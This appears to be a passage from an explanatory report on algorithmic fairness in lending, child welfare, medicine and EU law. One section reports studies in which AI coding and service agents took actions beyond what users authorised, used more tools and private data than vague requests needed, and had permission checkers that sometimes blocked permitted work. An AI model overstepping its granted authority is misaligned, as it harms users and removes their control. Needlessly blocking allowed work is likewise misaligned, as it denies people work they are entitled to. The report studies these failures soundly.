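Here h is the precision of the score, or 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. Suppose the group average is 0, h₀ is 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 1. An applicant with a score of 2 and a precision of 3 gets an estimate of 1.5, so the lender approves the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. That would reduce the precision from 3 to about 0.62 and the estimate to about 0.77, so the lender would reject a minority applicant with the same score.

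To fit the model, the researchers needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. US regulators periodically examine whether banks are meeting the credit needs of their local communities, including poorer ones, and banks make more loans shortly before these examinations. The researchers estimated that risk from the default rate on the additional loans.

About 35% of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with more than 50% of others. The model predicts that if minority applicants' credit scores were as precise as other people's, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half the rise would come from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the rise would be only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also reveal loans the lender should have refused.

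A missing input seems to be a large part of the problem, at least for minority applicants. But the calculation assumes less noise without identifying the data that would reduce it, and some of that data may not exist. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who cannot get credit do not build up a credit history, which keeps their later scores noisy. A chance to borrow may help these people more than a better scoring model would.

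### Records that are fuller for some people

Government agencies in the United States often hold health records for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. A mother who had four privately funded mental health appointments can therefore appear in the data as having had none.

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied the effect of uneven recording using one county's records of newborn children. They trained a model to predict which families would have a child removed by child protective services within three years. They then set the behavioural health fields to zero for every family not on Medicaid and retrained the model. When the model could select at most 10% of all families, this change made it select Medicaid families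 about 10% more often. The real effect could be larger, since the original data probably had gaps too.

Dropping the behavioural health fields reversed the disparity between Medicaid families and others instead of removing it. When the model selected fewer than about 7% of families, it also picked considerably more Black families. Whether selection harms a family depends on the programme. The county scheme that inspired the experiment offered voluntary support, but another programme could use a similar score to send investigators to families' homes.

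All of this is consistent with the inequality at the start of this section, because a partly empty field can lower the average error while shifting errors onto the people whose records are complete.

In theory, uneven recording can also have the opposite effect. Akpinar and colleagues show that a regression gives less weight to a field with false zeros and shifts weight to related features. Depending on how the features are related, a high cut-off can then select too many or too few people from the group with more gaps. In their experiments, it usually selected too few.

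They propose a correction that requires an estimate of m, the share of true values that the agency recorded. For each person, training minimises

(1/m) × loss with the recorded value − ((1 − m)/m) × loss with zero in its place.

On average over which values are missing, the second term cancels the effect of the false zeros and leaves the loss on complete data. But the model will still receive false zeros when it is in use, so the correct formula is not enough. In a test on criminal records, training only on people with non-zero entries recovered the right weights but made the disparity worse. Akpinar and colleagues therefore also replace each zero with an estimate of the average true value among people recorded as zero.

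Together, the two steps reduced the disparity considerably without making the predictions less accurate. The researchers had themselves created the gaps in those records, and they estimated m by assuming that values were missing at random within each group. As with the figures for undiagnosed diabetes in the previous section, the repair depends on information or assumptions from outside the records.

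### More people with biased labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested whether adding examples of a disadvantaged group can fix a model that treats the group badly. They varied how many members of the group were in the training data, alongside the corrupted labels described earlier. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model classified correctly.

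With the original labels, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap in any of eight comparisons. Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two. In one of these, which involved predicting men's and women's incomes, it rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Keeping all the women but switching 20% of their favourable labels to unfavourable also raised the gap to 0.21.

The researchers then combined the two changes. With 20% of the favourable labels switched, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. A model trained with the group can learn to give the same qualifications less weight for its members, while a model trained without it applies the rule it learned from everyone else.

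Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The one clear exception, in the comparison of married and unmarried people, went in the same direction even with the original labels. This is weak evidence for leaving people out, but it suggests that including them brings little benefit until someone corrects their labels.

### Permissions that an AI agent cannot see

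AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as deleting files or sending messages. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents did more than their users had allowed in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and the software it ran in.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot teach a model to avoid unauthorised actions because the model lacks a necessary input. A defamatory paragraph is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from examples to recognise and avoid it. But a command to delete a record may be fine for one user and forbidden for another. It is harmful if it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the text the model reads does not contain that information. Li and Zhao conclude that training can only teach surface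 clues that happened to accompany forbidden actions in the training examples.

Suppose two users both type "delete the old test files", but one means only their own files and the other means the whole team's. The model receives the same input in both cases but the right answer differs, which is noise in the sense used by Chen and colleagues. No amount of training on such requests can make the model right about both.

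Li and Zhao propose keeping A in separate software that checks every action before it happens. But a user or developer could also put A in the prompt, which would make the argument's premise false. An agent could also ask the user when a request is unclear, though Li and Zhao cite tests of tool choice in which models held back in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating permissions in the prompt. The study covered Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, three agents that write and run software. Each has a permission checker, usually a second language model, that approves or blocks proposed actions so that the user does not have to. On 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, the agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key did not allow. Of these,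 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, for example only those belonging to a particular user and project. They resubmitted the same actions to the checkers:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, permissions stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, permissions stated |
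|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using stronger models as checkers did not make up for the missing rule. Codex and Qwen Code approved slightly more forbidden actions than before. Claude Code approved far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer many of the requests, and Claude Code blocks the action when that happens. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

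Yang and colleagues also gave nine models extra facts about the objects, such as who owned them. Without the rule, the models approved 58% of forbidden actions with the basic information and 59% with all the extra facts. With the rule, the extra facts cut approvals from 9% to 1%. Telling a checker that a file belongs to a colleague does not help unless it is also told whether the user may delete colleagues' files. A developer who tested the extra facts without the rule would have wrongly concluded that they were useless.

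These results support Li and Zhao's diagnosis more than their claim that the solution must lie outside the model. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the permissions stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But checkers did not always use the information correctly. The product checkers still approved 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions. One model blocked 38% of permitted actions when given the basic information and the rule, about as many as without the rule.

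*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why an agent might overstep even when information is not the main problem. Suppose the agent's loss from failing to use a necessary tool is r times its loss from using an unnecessary one. It minimises its expected loss by using any tool whose probability of being necessary is above 1/(1 + r). If r is 4, the agent would open a customer's transaction history even if there were only a 21% chance that the task required it. This threshold matters a great deal when a request is vague but seldom when it is clear, because a clear request moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Adding information does not change the threshold, which reflects what the agent is trying to achieve.

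Zhang and colleagues present this as an interpretation and do not claim to have found such a calculation inside the models, but their results fit it fairly well. They gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the number of tools each model used with the minimum that the literal wording required. The models used almost exactly the minimum when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times the minimum when requests were vague. Some users might welcome the extra work. Of five changes to the prompt, only an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced the excess without making the models miss necessary tools.

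But another method reduced excess access to private data by 43% without any such list. The model had to justify each planned tool call from the user's request, and the system removed any call the model could not justify. For those calls, the request already contained enough information, but the agent had not acted on it.

An outside check of the kind Li and Zhao recommend could stop an agent or checker from ignoring a stated rule, but someone would still have to write the rule. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key. Open-ended tasks have no such key, and Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for those tasks as an open problem.

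## Should a model be given the protected characteristic?

Many people would object to a model receiving someone's race or sex even if that information made its predictions more accurate. The simplest policy, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, is to leave out such protected characteristics. If the parcel company deleted the sex column before training, two applicants whose forms differed only in sex would get the same score.

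*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls unawareness too permissive a standard, because proxy features such as postcodes can closely track the missing characteristic. Leaving out the characteristic also has a drawback when it would have helped the model interpret its other inputs.

### What "fairness through awareness" means

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. The "awareness" is of a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand. People sometimes use the phrase "fairness through awareness" for a different idea, which is giving the model the protected characteristic instead of withholding it.

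In their framework, a classifier M gives each person x a probability of each possible outcome, written M(x). The distance between two people, d(x, y), runs from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are "interview" and "no interview", D is the difference between the two people's chances of an interview. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance, the other must have a chance between 50% and 70%.

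Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies this rule. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the company choose the classifier that best serves its own interests among those that obey the rule. Finding that classifier is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently once somebody has supplied d.

Suppose Ana scored 70 on the parcel company's sorting test and Ben scored 60, but Ana's last employer had trained her for such tests and Ben had no training. One measure counts each point as a distance of 0.02, which puts them 0.2 apart, so the company can give Ana an 80% chance of an interview and Ben a 60% chance. Another measure first adds 10 points to the score of anyone without training, which puts them 0 apart, so the company must give them equal chances.

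The second measure needs an extra input, a record of each person's training. The company still has to decide whether it ought to make the allowance. That depends on a judgement about what applicants deserve and what the job is for, which more facts about Ana and Ben will not settle. Dwork and colleagues mention a real parallel in college admissions, where some offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

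*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) says the measure of similarity should ideally reflect the truth about who is similar, but will usually be society's best current approximation. It wants the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggests that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also notes that the people who set the policy have to define the measure, and that this is not simple. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the work by asking a panel of experts to judge only a small sample of pairs, but this gives a weaker guarantee and still requires the experts to make the value judgement.

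Dwork and colleagues prove that treating similar people similarly ensures that two groups get interviews at the same rate only when the measure of similarity places the groups close together. If it places them far apart, anyone who wants equal rates has to change the measure or relax the rule that similar people be treated similarly.

### Predict with everything, then decide

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding an algorithm to race is misleading and may do harm. They write, "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." In their view, a designer who cares about equity should predict outcomes as accurately as possible, using race if it helps, and then apply that preference when deciding how to use the predictions.

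Imagine a college that wants students who will do well and also wants more students from a disadvantaged group. Let p be an applicant's probability of doing well, given everything the college knows. If the college values admitting someone from the disadvantaged group as much as an extra λ of probability, each applicant is worth

p + λ for members of the disadvantaged group, and p for everyone else.

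The college should admit the applicants with the highest totals. This means using one cut-off, t, for most applicants and a lower one, t − λ, for the disadvantaged group. A college that cares more about equity has a larger λ but wants the same accurate estimate of p.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on college admissions and found that including race can increase both equity and efficiency. An invented example shows how both can improve. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, and students in group B went to schools that prepared them less well for the entrance test. The same test score therefore suggests a stronger student in group B than in group A.

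| Group | High test scores | Middling test scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 applicants, of whom 80% would do well | 60 applicants, of whom 50% would do well |
| B | 20 applicants, of whom 90% would do well | 60 applicants, of whom 70% would do well |

A model given only test scores predicts an 82.5% chance of success for high scorers and 60% for middling ones. The college admits all 80 high scorers and fills the last 20 places by lot from the middling scorers, with 10 going to each group on average. If the model also includes group membership, the college gives all 20 of those places to group B, and more of the admitted students succeed. If the college then wants 10 more students from group B, it can admit them in place of 10 high scorers from group A. On average, this means one fewer successful student, a tradeoff that everyone can see.

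The argument assumes that the label is the true target. Suppose lecturers mark students in group B harshly, so that these students' recorded success rates are 25 percentage points too low. The model that isn't given the group still ranks high scorers above middling ones, so its choices do not change, but the model that is given the group now ranks group B's middling scorers last.

| Model | Students admitted from group B | Admitted students who would do well |
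|---|---|---|
| Without the group, fair or harsh marks | 30 | 78 |
| With the group, fair marks | 40 | 80 |
| With the group, harsh marks | 20 | 76 |

The same extra input improves both results when the labels are sound and worsens both when they are biased. A lower cut-off for group B could undo the damage from the harsh marking, which lowers all of the group's predictions equally. But the college would need outside evidence of the size of the bias, as with the postcodes and medical spending. The law may also forbid separate cut-offs.

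### When race makes up for poor records

In the college example, a test score meant different things for different people. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found a similar pattern in real medical data. Doctors ask patients whether any relatives have had colorectal cancer, because a family history usually raises the risk. But earlier studies found that White patients know more about their family history and have more complete records of it. A record that lists no family history might therefore be less reassuring for a Black patient.

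The data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed colorectal cancer. But only 5.9% of Black participants had reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of White participants. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants.

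Zink and colleagues then built two models from family history, age, sex, previous screening and habits such as smoking. In the race-blind model, family history necessarily had the same weight for everyone, and it raised the odds by 26%. The other model included race and allowed the weight of family history to differ between Black and White participants. In that model, family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, the estimated odds were 38% higher for Black participants than for similar White participants.

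The race-blind model underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race made the predictions more accurate for both groups. The overall ranking hardly improved, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613. But among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. A clinic that removed race to protect Black patients could therefore have recommended fewer of them for screening.

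Zink and colleagues think that under-reported family history is an important cause of the difference, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Under-reporting affects only the comparison group, by including people who do have a family history. If a family history actually raises the odds by 74% for everyone, and all the reported ones are correct, nearly half of the Black participants who reported none would need to have one for the measured increase to fall to 29%, the top of the confidence interval. Mistaken reports of cancer in the family, or differences in screening, may also have contributed.

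The cause matters little for predicting risk, but it matters to anyone who hopes better records would make race unnecessary. Zink and colleagues also warn that adding race may not help if the label is biased or if the model fits chance patterns in its training data.

### When the characteristic makes predictions worse

The colorectal cancer model could give family history a separate weight for each race. Developers often just add a column for the characteristic instead, which in a simple model raises or lowers the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that this can make predictions worse for some of the people whose characteristics the model uses.

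In one invented example with 101 people, all the young men and old women are ill, and all the young women and old men are healthy. A model without age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy, and is wrong about the 50 who are ill. A model with both can add one amount for being young and another for being female, but no two amounts give the right answer for all four groups. At best, it classifies three groups correctly and wrongly predicts illness for all 24 young women. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all the remaining errors are for young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

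Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using such characteristics:

- Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model trained without the characteristics.
- No group should be able to get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another group.

They tested these conditions on six medical datasets, using the common method of regression with a column for each characteristic. In four of the six, at least one group had significantly more errors than one of the conditions allows. In data on sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. They found similar effects on test data.

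No single technique solved the problem everywhere. Training a separate model for each group removed every violation in one dataset, but in another it increased errors by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30, presumably because there were too few examples of them.

In another study, researchers predicted which of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury would die in intensive care. Adding race and sex made the predictions better overall but worse for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". The error rate for men in the "other" group would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported a different race. These estimates are rough because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups. A hospital could fix the problem by using the model without race and sex for the groups whose outcomes that model predicts better.

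Kleinberg and colleagues' argument concerns an ideal predictor, so these results do not refute it, but a real model can use a characteristic badly. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend putting race into a clinical model only when there is evidence of a gain. They would still collect data on race, because a hospital needs it to measure how well the model works for each group.

Including a protected characteristic can also distort a model's predictions when the training data come from unusual patients. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues discuss a score that hospitals use to decide which heart-failure patients need intensive care. The score rates Black patients as lower risk because fewer of them died in the hospitals that supplied the data. One possible reason is that the Black patients admitted there had unusually good access to care.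 If so, the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients at a hospital that mainly serves poor people.

### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney function by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This rate is hard to measure directly, so they estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard equations used to also include race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more creatinine.

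A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. If patients needed an estimate of 20 or below to join a transplant list, a patient with an uncorrected estimate of 18 would get nearly 21 after the correction and would not qualify. Critics say that the correction made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed their diagnoses and transplants, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* repeats this criticism.

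Coots and colleagues, who reviewed seven disputed health algorithms, disagree. They argue that the race term was there to make the estimates match real kidney function in each group, and that the equations that included race were largely accurate. Many hospitals removed the race term by reporting the "White/other" estimate for everyone. According to the review, this typically underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so some may have received a wrong diagnosis or unnecessary treatment.

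Measured filtration is much closer to what doctors want to know than medical spending was, so the label is not the main issue here. If the review is right, the correction for race made the estimates accurate on average, but it could still be wrong for an individual whose muscle mass, or whatever else caused the difference, was not typical of the group. Researchers have since replaced race in one of the main equations with cystatin C, another substance in the blood and a more direct measurement than race, and the new estimates are approximately accurate for both groups.

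Policymakers may still want to give more kidneys to Black patients, even if that sometimes means choosing a healthier patient over a sicker one. Coots and colleagues think policymakers should make that choice directly instead of relying on an equation that underestimates kidney function, because doctors use the same estimates to choose drugs and other treatments. This applies Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to medicine.

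### How much does removing race cost?

Coots and colleagues warn that popular ways of making health algorithms fairer can leave people in every racial group worse off. They use diabetes to illustrate the harm of removing race as an input. With survey data on about 18,000 American adults, they trained one model on age and body mass index and another on those inputs plus race and ethnicity. The label included a blood test result, so the models were not just learning who had been diagnosed.

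Guidelines recommend screening anyone whose estimated risk is above 1.5%. The race-blind model underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. Using it would therefore lead some Asian patients to miss a worthwhile test and some White patients to take an unnecessary one.

These errors made little difference. The two models agreed on the recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the others had risks close to the threshold, where the drawbacks and benefits of screening nearly cancel. Using race increased the estimated total benefit of screening by only 0.2%, and the gains were similarly small across racial groups. This calculation used a simplified measure of benefit and left out possible harms of using race, such as stigma. So removing race can hurt every group, but in this case the harm was so small that a reasonable person might accept it.

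Coots and colleagues find larger problems with rules that force equal screening rates. For lung cancer, they use a threshold of 2% risk, above which a scan is expected to do more good than harm. In their data, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people and 35% of Asian people were above it. Screening 62% of each group would mean raising the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lowering it to 1.2% for Asian people. As a result, many Black people would lose a scan likely to help them, and many Asian people would get a scan unlikely to help them.

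The advice to put equity into the decision rule has limits. A college has a fixed number of places, so a lower cut-off for one group gives its members something they want. Medical scans are not scarce in this way, and moving the cut-off only gives people worse medical advice.

### Using the characteristic only in training

As a compromise, some developers use the protected characteristic during training to make outcomes more equal, then withhold it when the model is in use. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) show in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that this approach is flawed because the finished model, without the characteristic as an input, can only help a group by rewarding other features that its members tend to have.

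In one simulation, an employer hired people for their work experience, and women had less of it on average. The data also recorded hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women, but not given anyone's sex when in use, learned to favour long hair. This helped men with long hair and hurt women with short hair. An audit that only compared the hiring rates of men and women would have missed this.

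If the other features reveal the characteristic completely, such a model treats the groups differently, as if it had received the characteristic. If they reveal it only partly, the model also reorders people within each group for irrelevant reasons. Lipton and colleagues show that openly using a different cut-off for each group can achieve the same equality with more accurate decisions. They assume that the labels are correct, as Kleinberg and colleagues do in their argument.

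### What EU law allows

A developer who keeps ethnicity out of a model may still need data on it to check the model for bias. Dwork and colleagues similarly note that an auditor can apply their rule using data the classifier never receives. But EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, though not sex or age.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, use special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4a keeps this permission for those providers and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems,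 and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The newly included organisations may use the data only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and Article 4a does not oblige them to look for such bias.

An organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the data, limit access and re-use, and not share it with anyone else. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to limit the exception to what is strictly necessary, and the final text does so.

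The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers can already use the exception to prepare for them.

A separate proposal would change the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The proposal was still a proposal on 17 November, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described a trade union institute's concern that it would weaken workers' data rights.

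Article 4a allows a company to use ethnicity to find and correct bias. A company could measure a hiring model's errors for each ethnic group, then correct the labels or retrain the model. The exception probably does not cover a model that needs every new applicant's ethnicity to make predictions, since the company would have to delete the data after correcting the bias. A hospital that wanted to use race to make predictions, as the colorectal cancer model did, would need another legal basis, such as the GDPR's provisions on medical care.

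## How do other inputs stand in for a characteristic that was removed?

Deleting a characteristic from the training data does not change the labels. If the characteristic helped predict those labels, training will push the model to use any remaining inputs that carry the same information.

Suppose the parcel company's managers had marked down women instead of night staff. Half the workers are women, and both sexes deserve an average rating of 3.5, but the women received an average of 3.0. A model given each applicant's sex predicts 3.5 for men and 3.0 for women. The company then deletes the sex column and retrains the model.

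The form also includes a question about volunteer work, which 60% of the women and 40% of the men do. Volunteering has no effect on how well anyone sorts parcels. But 60% of the volunteers are women, so volunteers have an average rating of 3.5 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 3.2, while everyone else averages 3.3. The new model therefore subtracts 0.1 for volunteering. The old model gave volunteering no weight because sex already accounted for the difference.

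One such clue does little harm, since women's predictions average only 0.02 below men's. Suppose the form has many such yes/no questions, each with the same 60–40 split and each unrelated to the others among people of the same sex. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds that the applicant is a woman by 1.5, so five answers pointing the same way give odds of about 7.6 to 1.

| Number of clues | How often the clues identify an applicant's sex correctly | Average penalty for women in the new model |
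|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.28 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.47 |

With 101 clues, the model restores nearly all of the half-point penalty, although no single question looks suspicious. It does this by adding up many small penalties, without having to work out anyone's sex as a separate step. Men who answer as most women do get these penalties too. Real clues overlap, so a real form with 101 questions would probably reveal less about a person's sex.

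### When a stand-in also matters in its own right

The managers' ratings were biased, but other inputs also stand in for a forbidden characteristic when the label is sound and the characteristic really does predict it. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes a hypothetical life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers.

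The insurer has no genetic data and may not know why the group matters. Prince and Schwarcz would still call this proxy discrimination, which they define as a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, and that is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. Here, group membership helps predict claims because it carries genetic information.

One proposed statistical check is to add the protected characteristic to the model and see whether the suspect feature still predicts the outcome. If the insurer's model included genetic risk, group membership would probably stop predicting claims. If the model included race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. So the insurer is using group membership as a proxy for genetic risk, not race, even though its prices may hurt Black customers more than others.

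Volunteering fails this check completely, because volunteers get the same ratings as other people of the same sex. Many features, however, carry some information about a person's work and some about their sex. Suppose instead that volunteers do work worth 0.2 more than other people of the same sex. Without the sex column, the model gives them only 0.1 extra, because it also subtracts 0.1 for resembling women.

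One possible remedy that Prince and Schwarcz list is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted features. The company could do this by restoring sex as an input during training, so that the model learns separate weights of +0.2 for volunteering and −0.5 for being a woman. When scoring new applicants, the company would enter the same value for sex for everybody, so only the +0.2 for volunteering would distinguish them. Unlike in the hiring model that learned to favour long hair, rewarding irrelevant features would not improve this model's predictions in training. But the method needs data on the removed characteristic, and it separates the two effects this cleanly only if volunteering has the same predictive value for both sexes.

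Whether more data would help depends on why the characteristic predicts the label. Prince and Schwarcz describe an indirect kind of proxy discrimination, in which a characteristic is useful only because it stands in for something the data could have included. For example, race might predict missed loan payments because the lender has no record of applicants' savings. Adding savings to the data would then make race, and the proxies for race, less useful for predicting missed payments.

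A gene that causes cancer is different, because no ordinary consumer data measure the same risk more directly. More customer data only gives the model more ways to infer who carries the gene. Prince and Schwarcz think proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable in such cases, and that banning the obvious proxies leads models to find less obvious ones. The table above shows how that can happen, though it also suggests a model with few inputs might have limited success. Extra data can also make things worse when the label is biased, as with the women's ratings.

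### Removing race from a mortgage model

When customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued it, answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender". New York's financial regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. But Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* argues that the bank's answer could not have settled whether the card discriminated, because a model can use a characteristic that is not among its inputs.

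Gillis demonstrates this with mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The data include more than 40 details about each application, including the applicant's debts, credit history and employment, as well as race, age and marital status. They do not show who later repaid, so Gillis fitted a formula that excluded race to the lenders' decisions to approve or reject applications. She adjusted the results to match published default rates and used them to simulate which borrowers would default. She trained a model on 2,000 applicants and tested it on 2,000 others.

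US lenders may not discriminate by age or marital status. Gillis used the other variables to predict whether applicants were above or below the median age, with an AUC of 0.84, and whether they were married, with an AUC of 0.90. Those variables were mostly traditional lending data, and she expects shopping records or phone data to reveal more.

She then trained a model to predict default without using race. Its median predicted risk was higher for minority applicants than for White applicants. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the narrowing occurred because the model had less information to distinguish applicants, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together.

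The formula that generated the simulated defaults did not use race directly, so the remaining gap came from other differences between the groups that affected default. The gap is therefore evidence that removing inputs doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, but weaker evidence that the model reconstructed race from the inputs that remained.

Gillis also objects that removing variables by their correlation with race overlooks combinations of variables. Suppose all the women from one training college ask for day shifts and all the women from another ask for nights, while the men do the opposite. If these four groups are the same size, neither the college nor the shift alone predicts an applicant's sex, but the two together predict it perfectly. A company that checked one feature at a time would keep both.

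A stricter rule would allow only inputs on an approved list. In Gillis's simulation, a model limited to a few traditional inputs predicted default less accurately. It could also shut people out. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old to score. Records of rent payments might help some of them get a loan, but a list of traditional inputs would leave those records out. (Gillis also gives an invented example in which adding race narrows the gap, for much the same reason as in the college example in the previous section.)

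She would have regulators test what comes out of a model instead. The lender would choose its inputs and algorithm, and the regulator would run the finished pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator would then ask two things:

- Do borrowers in similar situations get similar prices, whatever their race?
- Are the gaps between groups larger or smaller than under a baseline, such as the lender's older method?

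Answering the first question requires deciding which differences between borrowers should count, which Gillis says is a value judgement. If everything that predicts default counted as a legitimate difference, every accurate model would pass. The second question avoids that problem, but a lender can pass by being slightly better than a bad predecessor, so she suggests raising the baseline over time. The regulator could also keep its test borrowers secret, which would stop lenders from tuning a model to the test as the parcel company did with its mock applications.

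### The case for checking inputs

US discrimination law has two main branches. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Such a rule is unlawful, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), unless it serves a substantial and important interest that could not be served in a less discriminatory way.

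Bartlett, Morse and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Accountability* that antidiscrimination law already contains a test for which inputs a model may use. They take it from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case. A prison system wanted guards strong enough for the job, but it set a minimum height and weight instead of measuring strength, and this excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected the rule because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job needed.

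The "input accountability test" turns this reasoning into statistics. The developer first has to establish that the target, such as strength, is a legitimate business need. The next step is to split each input into a part that tracks the target and a remainder:

height = a + b × strength + remainder.

The developer then checks whether the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic. If women are shorter than equally strong men, their remainders will be lower on average, and height fails the check. An input can pass even if it leads the employer to hire fewer women, as long as the difference comes from the target itself.

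The input test is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's check. Taller men tend to be stronger than shorter men, so height still helps predict strength once sex is known. But height fails the input test because a minimum height would turn away women who are strong enough. Testing strength directly would have solved the prison's problem by changing the input and keeping the target.

Bartlett and colleagues think that tests of outcomes can permit illegitimate discrimination, or lead to corrections that courts would probably strike down. They also reject the idea that a firm can defend a model just by showing that it predicts well. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a similar defence for lenders whose inputs were not close substitutes for a protected characteristic, but it dropped the sections on algorithms from the final rule in 2020.

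Gillis doubts that even ordinary credit data would pass the input test, and thinks the test might rule out individual loan pricing. In slides for *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues report that the test gave workable results for firms when they applied it to lending. That addresses her doubt in one setting, but checking inputs separately would still miss combinations like the college and the shift.

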